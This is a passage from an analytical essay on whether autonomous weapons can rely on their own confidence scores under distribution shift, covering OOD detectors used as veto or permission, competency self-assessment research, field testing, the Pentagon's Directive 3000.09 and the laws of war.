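A monitor with different information can do more. Suppose the 260 vehicles that show signature A are also checked with a heat sensor, which responds to 90 per cent of military vehicles and 10 per cent of civilian ones, whether or not they show A.

| Of the 260 vehicles with A | Weak bridge | Military departure | Netting |
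|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sensor responds | 192 | 90 | 154 |
| Of these, military | 187 (97%) | 72 (80%) | 144 (94%) |

The sensor makes approvals more accurate in all three cases, and the number of responses shows which case is true. But this works only if the rates of 90 and 10 per cent still hold. Suppose that, in the case in which the military vehicles have left, a hot day makes the sensor respond to two-thirds of the civilian vehicles with A. It then responds to 72 military and 120 civilian vehicles, and the total of 192 is the same as the number expected with the weak bridge. Only 38 per cent of the vehicles that pass both checks are military.

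The extra sensor therefore replaces one assumption with another. That can be an improvement if the new assumption is easier to justify or harder for an enemy to break. A report from somebody who can see the vehicles up close would be better still, but then the weapon's own confidence would no longer be the only basis for firing.

### A batch test before the attack

An army could instead collect unlabelled images of the target area a few hours before an attack and run a test of the kind Klivans and colleagues designed, which either certifies a classifier or withholds certification. Even a crude version would probably have withheld it from desert-trained algorithms in the Philippines. Such a test would clearly improve on a threshold alone. But existing proofs cover simple rules and small networks that the testing algorithm itself trains, and a weapon would have trouble meeting the conditions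 for certification even if someone extended the proofs to modern recognisers.

The certificate assumes that one rule labels both old and new data well. Decoys and captured vehicles can break that assumption while the images still look normal, so nothing in them would cause the test to refuse.

The batch also has to be large enough. If a reconnaissance drone photographs 12 vehicles and none falls in the region where the classifier might be wrong, the army can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 22 per cent of such vehicles would fall there. Video doesn't solve this, because 300 frames of the same 12 vehicles are much closer to 12 independent examples than to 300.

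Conditions then have to stay the same until the last shot, but the attack itself changes them. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia came in waves. If drones attacked a tank column that way, the later ones would meet smoke, fire and wrecked vehicles that weren't in the batch, and Maven's algorithms had trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets.

Finally, the weapon needs a safe way to refuse. An army that runs the test before launch can call off the attack, so the test best suits planned strikes on fixed targets. Refusal is harder for a drone already in the air without a radio link, because it can't contact an operator and still carries its explosive. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently never reached its intended target. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. Refusal is harder still for a ship under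 missile attack, because the missile may hit if the ship holds fire.

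## Uses of self-assessment that remain sound in weapons

A low confidence score can be a good reason to hold fire even where a high score isn't a good reason to shoot. The score serves as permission if a high value is enough to allow fire, and as a veto if a low value stops fire that something else, such as a commander's decision, has already approved. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Canal and colleagues mention decision-makers who go ahead with a high-risk action only if an AI system's confidence is above a threshold. That threshold is a veto only if they have other grounds for the action. Otherwise, it is permission.

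### One detector, used both ways

In an invented example, people have approved 100 engagements. The 20 on unfamiliar inputs are all wrong, and the 80 on familiar inputs are all right. An OOD detector checks each engagement just before the weapon fires. It misses 60 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, close to the CORE detector's average FPR@95, and blocks 5 per cent of familiar ones. It therefore stops 8 wrong engagements and 4 right ones, and lets 12 wrong ones pass.

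Now suppose the weapon also finds 100 targets that nobody has approved. Of these, 40 are right and familiar, and 60 are wrong and unfamiliar. If the weapon is allowed to fire at any target that passes the detector, it attacks 38 of the right targets and 36 of the wrong ones.

| | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by people, no detector | 80 | 20 | 20% |
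| Approved by people, detector as veto | 76 | 12 | 14% |
| Approved by nobody, detector as permission | 38 | 36 | 49% |

The detector is equally poor in both uses. As a veto, it can only remove engagements from a list, so it can't increase the number of wrong ones, whatever the shift and however badly it works. Even a detector that rejected half the list at random would cut the wrong engagements from 20 to about 10, though it would also cut the right ones from 80 to about 40.

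The guarantee covers only the number of wrong engagements, not their share, which would rise if the detector mostly blocked right ones. It also assumes that a weapon blocked from one engagement won't start another, but a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, might go on to attack something else. And if the 4 right engagements that the detector blocks are against missiles heading for a ship, holding fire could kill the crew.

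Designers also can't count on stopping those 8 errors, because a detector may do much worse on the next kind of unfamiliar input. A cautious designer would plan for 20 wrong engagements in 100 and treat any that the detector stops as a bonus.

An enemy can exploit a veto too. If bold stripes painted on a truck push it out of distribution, a weapon with a good detector won't attack it, so the paint protects the truck better as the detector improves. Commanders would then have a reason to loosen the threshold or switch the veto off.

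### Relaxing because a veto exists

A veto reduces wrong engagements only if people approve the same targets as before. Suppose the operators in the illustration become less careful because they expect the detector to catch their mistakes. If they approve 34 wrong targets instead of 20, about 20 still get past the detector, as many as without the veto. With a weaker detector that misses 90 per cent of wrong targets, 23 wrong approvals are enough to cancel the benefit.

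*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that is relevant to this risk, although the experiment didn't test a veto. The 255 participants, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer, and decided whether to authorise or cancel each delivery. Their pay rose with each successful delivery, fell sharply if they authorised one that ended in capture, and fell slightly if they cancelled. Some participants also received the vehicle's reports on its own competence, which were of two kinds. Those who received both kinds completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the vehicle.

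Trust rose only slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that participants weren't simply reassured by having a report. That is encouraging, but the penalties in the experiment favoured caution. An operator in combat may have the opposite incentive, because a real target that escapes can kill people on their own side. The vehicle's reports were also useful, and people might take longer to notice that a veto has stopped working.

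A weapon with a veto needs no less testing than one without, because the grounds for approving an engagement come from testing and not from the veto. Organisations too can become less careful when a weapon has a veto, and a programme manager who is short of time might cite it as a reason to test less.

### What researchers have built

Israelsen and colleagues developed the factorized machine self-confidence framework, which divides a machine's assessment of its own competence into five factors: the likely outcome of the task, the quality of the planning method, the quality of the machine's model of the world, the match between its goals and the user's, and its past experience. They worked out the outcome and planning factors in detail and discussed possible approaches to the other three.

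The planning factor compares the machine's planner with a slower, trusted one, and a score of 1 means that the two are equally good. A planner that looked seven moves ahead scored 0.99 on a road map with 13 intersections, but 0.37 on a map with 45. The assessment therefore succeeded in showing that a method that had worked on one map was inadequate on another. But the program had the new map, so this was a harder task, not an unknown change in the world.

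Checking the machine's model of the world would be more relevant to distribution shift. One way to do this is to compare what the machine predicted with what then happened. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the delivery vehicle couldn't do this before its first delivery on a new road network, because it would have no records from there. A weapon would also have no records before its first shot in a new place.

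The framework also largely assumes that the machine perceives its surroundings correctly. It assesses decisions based on the machine's beliefs about those surroundings, whereas a target recogniser's errors lie in the beliefs themselves. The researchers say that the method can miss unknown unknowns and that an agent can at best detect "whatever it is designed to look for".

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, extended the outcome factor to a small fixed-wing surveillance drone. The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many as possible of six sites. Before the mission, a program simulated it 25 times and compared the results with what the user wanted. The score is

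(U − L) / (U + L)

Each run that meets the requirement adds 1 to U, plus any excess. Each run that falls short adds the shortfall to L. Suppose the user wants at least three visits, and the drone makes four visits in 4 runs, three in 9 runs, two in 9 runs, one in 2 runs and none in 1 run. Then U is 17 and L is 16, so the score is 0.03, or an even chance. If the user wants four visits, U is 4, L is 37 and the score is −0.80, which the researchers label "very bad".

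Those counts are invented, but they match the average of 2.5 visits and the standard deviation of 1 that Conlon and colleagues report for a wind of about 7 metres a second. In calm air, the drone almost always made three visits. The wind also cut the average remaining battery charge from 52 to 27 per cent. So the scores changed when the weather got worse, and their form was one that an operator with little training could use.

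The whole study took place in simulation. The drone's model learned from 40,000 simulated flights, and the paper doesn't state whether they included the stronger wind. The assessments came from the same simulator, with the wind already set to the right value. Conlon and colleagues compared the results for the two winds with each other, not with real flights, so the study can't show what happens if the simulator or the forecast is wrong. They warn that a change in weather, a new task or an adversary could invalidate an assessment once the drone is in the air. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop to reassess, because it has to keep moving to stay up.

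In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) aimed to recognise the conditions automatically. They work for the defence company BAE Systems, and DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme funded the research. Their neural network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated car, which had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

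A second program learned which conditions affected the network's performance and which patterns of internal activity usually went with them. If the network responded to a dark image with a pattern that normally occurs only in sunshine, the program could treat this as a warning. It could also suggest a different action when it predicted that the network would fail, which is closer to vetoing the network's action than to authorizing it.

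The program identified over 95 per cent of the conditions that mattered and correctly predicted the network's pattern of activity 90 per cent of the time. It scored 80 per cent at predicting performance from a simple summary of the conditions and 99 per cent from all the detail it had learned. These are good results, but Planer and Sierchio report no test on a condition left out of training, such as snow, and none on real photographs. The 99 per cent, like the accuracy figures for the network itself, therefore applies only to conditions like those in the simulator.

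Systems that assess their own competence are still useful before a mission, when a person has to choose a machine or a route and can check the weather independently. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists a further intended use of DARPA's programme, "determining the level of autonomy to be granted". If a favourable report on its own competence is enough for a weapon to receive more autonomy, the report again serves as permission, but earlier in the mission.

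### What people outside the weapon can add

A weapon that can't certify itself can still operate within limits that people have tested. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests using it only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where most buses are then parked.

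Suppose that by day the area contains 20 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses. The drone would attack about 20 armoured vehicles and 5 buses, so a fifth of its targets would be wrong. If only 2 buses remain outside the excluded zones at night, it would attack a bus in about one mission in five, and about 1 per cent of its targets would be wrong. This improvement comes from a map of schools and from knowing where buses spend the night, neither of which is in the drone's images, while the recogniser stays the same.

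But night images are also a covariate shift. If the weapon was tested by day, the figures of 99 and 10 per cent may not hold after dark, so the limit that makes it safer also requires the developers to test it again at night. To be 95 per cent confident that it mistakes no more than 1 per cent of buses, they would need 299 independent trials without a mistake, which would take ten nights at 30 trials a night. The map must also be current, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

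Recent labels from the field can show whether those test results still apply. In the earlier vehicle example, inspecting 50 vehicles with signature A would almost certainly have distinguished the weak bridge from the military departure. If each inspection takes ten minutes, one team needs more than eight hours, and an audit that covers every class needs far more labels. Because the results take time to collect and then start to go out of date, they are more useful for a front that changes over weeks than for a column that arrives tomorrow under new camouflage.

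A person who decides on each engagement can respond to conditions that nobody tested, but is a much better safeguard with evidence that the weapon lacks. An operator who sees only the weapon's image, labelled "launcher", may approve an attack on the lorry in the clearing for the same reason the recogniser misidentified it. A scout's report or an intercepted radio message could expose the mistake. Getting such evidence might take minutes or hours, and the operator needs a working link to the weapon.

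A ship's crew has only 67 seconds to respond to a missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second. For Conlon and colleagues' drone, the simulations alone took about 47 seconds on a laptop, so even a self-assessment can be too slow. In such cases the crew can only decide in advance, by defining a zone and a type of target for which the weapon may fire.

Deciding in advance adds no delay at the moment of firing, but the information behind the decision gets older. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for up to 24 hours. By the time it finds a tank, the commander's knowledge of the area may be a day old, and the tank may have driven from an open field into a town. A shorter mission over a smaller area reduces this problem, but the weapon will also find fewer targets.

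### The Pentagon's directive

US policy already includes a kind of veto. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders intend. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

A weapon can use a clock to detect when its time is up and, unless jamming interferes, a navigation system to detect when it has left its area. But the directive also includes environmental constraints. A weapon can measure some of the relevant conditions, such as wind, but the failures of OOD detectors suggest that it will often miss changes in what its targets and their surroundings look like. A weapon that relies on its camera alone may therefore be unable to meet this requirement in full.

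The directive relies mainly on testing and human review, rather than on the weapon's own assessment. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Officials must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

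A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but any new approvals add to the time retraining takes. The rules also have exceptions. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, Congress has enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive.

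On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also orders annual reviews, the first fixed schedule for revising the policy since it began in 2012. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions. A newer version may since have replaced the 2023 text.

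A yearly review could help by giving officials a regular chance to add what they have learned about failures in the field. The risk is that a faster process will cut the tests. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent harm if an update shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians or friendly troops so that an allied country would restrict American bases.

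### Doubt in the laws of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A similar rule covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but it accepts the broader duties to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm as customary law.

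Designers can reasonably translate "doubt" into a number and use it as a veto, for example by programming the weapon to hold fire when its confidence is below 0.9. A careful attacker would want to know about a low score, and ignoring it could be hard to defend.

A high score doesn't remove doubt in the same way. Trumbull argues that the legal duties apply to people, who can't delegate them to machines, and that the law requires reasonable judgements based on the information people have or should have. A commander who knows that nobody has tested the weapon in snow has a reason to doubt a high score there, because the score doesn't account for the lack of testing.

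A recogniser estimates the probability that an object is a bridge, but even a perfectly calibrated estimate does not establish whether the bridge is a lawful target. That depends on the bridge's location, purpose or use, and on the advantage of destroying it at that moment. Two identical bridges can differ in legal status because troops cross only one of them.

The law does not demand certainty. Soldiers routinely act on incomplete information, and long-range missiles hit targets whose surroundings may have changed since launch. In Trumbull's view, whether uncertainty about an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on the weapon, the place and how its operator uses it. A commander could therefore lawfully use a weapon that can't certify itself, but would need grounds other than the weapon's own confidence for expecting it to work.

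International rules may eventually cover this in more detail. In November 2026 governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported. International forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Developers and the military case

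A company that makes an AI model can also restrict its use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, whose new policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use", took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 then ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products.

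A developer knows a good deal about how it trained and tested a model, and a limit based on that knowledge is the kind of outside information that a weapon lacks. Anthropic's refusal is such a limit, although it doesn't measure how often its models would choose the wrong target. If suppliers can no longer set these limits, the Pentagon has to rely more on its own testing.

The military case for autonomy is serious. Trumbull lists advantages such as speed and the ability to operate in swarms, work under jamming, and find targets whose location was unknown at launch. An army that waits for a human decision on every shot may lose people to an enemy that doesn't. NSPM-11 accordingly aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Requiring proof of reliability in every possible condition would rule out almost any weapon.

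This case is strongest when the right decision hardly depends on the weapon's confidence. Suppose an object is heading for a ship, and the crew judge that failing to stop a missile would be 20 times as bad as shooting down a harmless drone. Firing is then the better choice if the chance of a missile is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If everything the crew know puts that chance between 25 and 90 per cent, they should fire without trying to narrow the range further.

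If the object could be an airliner, the crew might judge a wrong shot to be at least as bad as a missed missile. The chance of a missile would then have to be above 50 per cent, which falls inside their range, so they would need to know how reliable the identification is. A transponder signal or a list of scheduled flights could help them decide. They couldn't rely on the recogniser's own confidence to decide unless someone had checked it in similar conditions.
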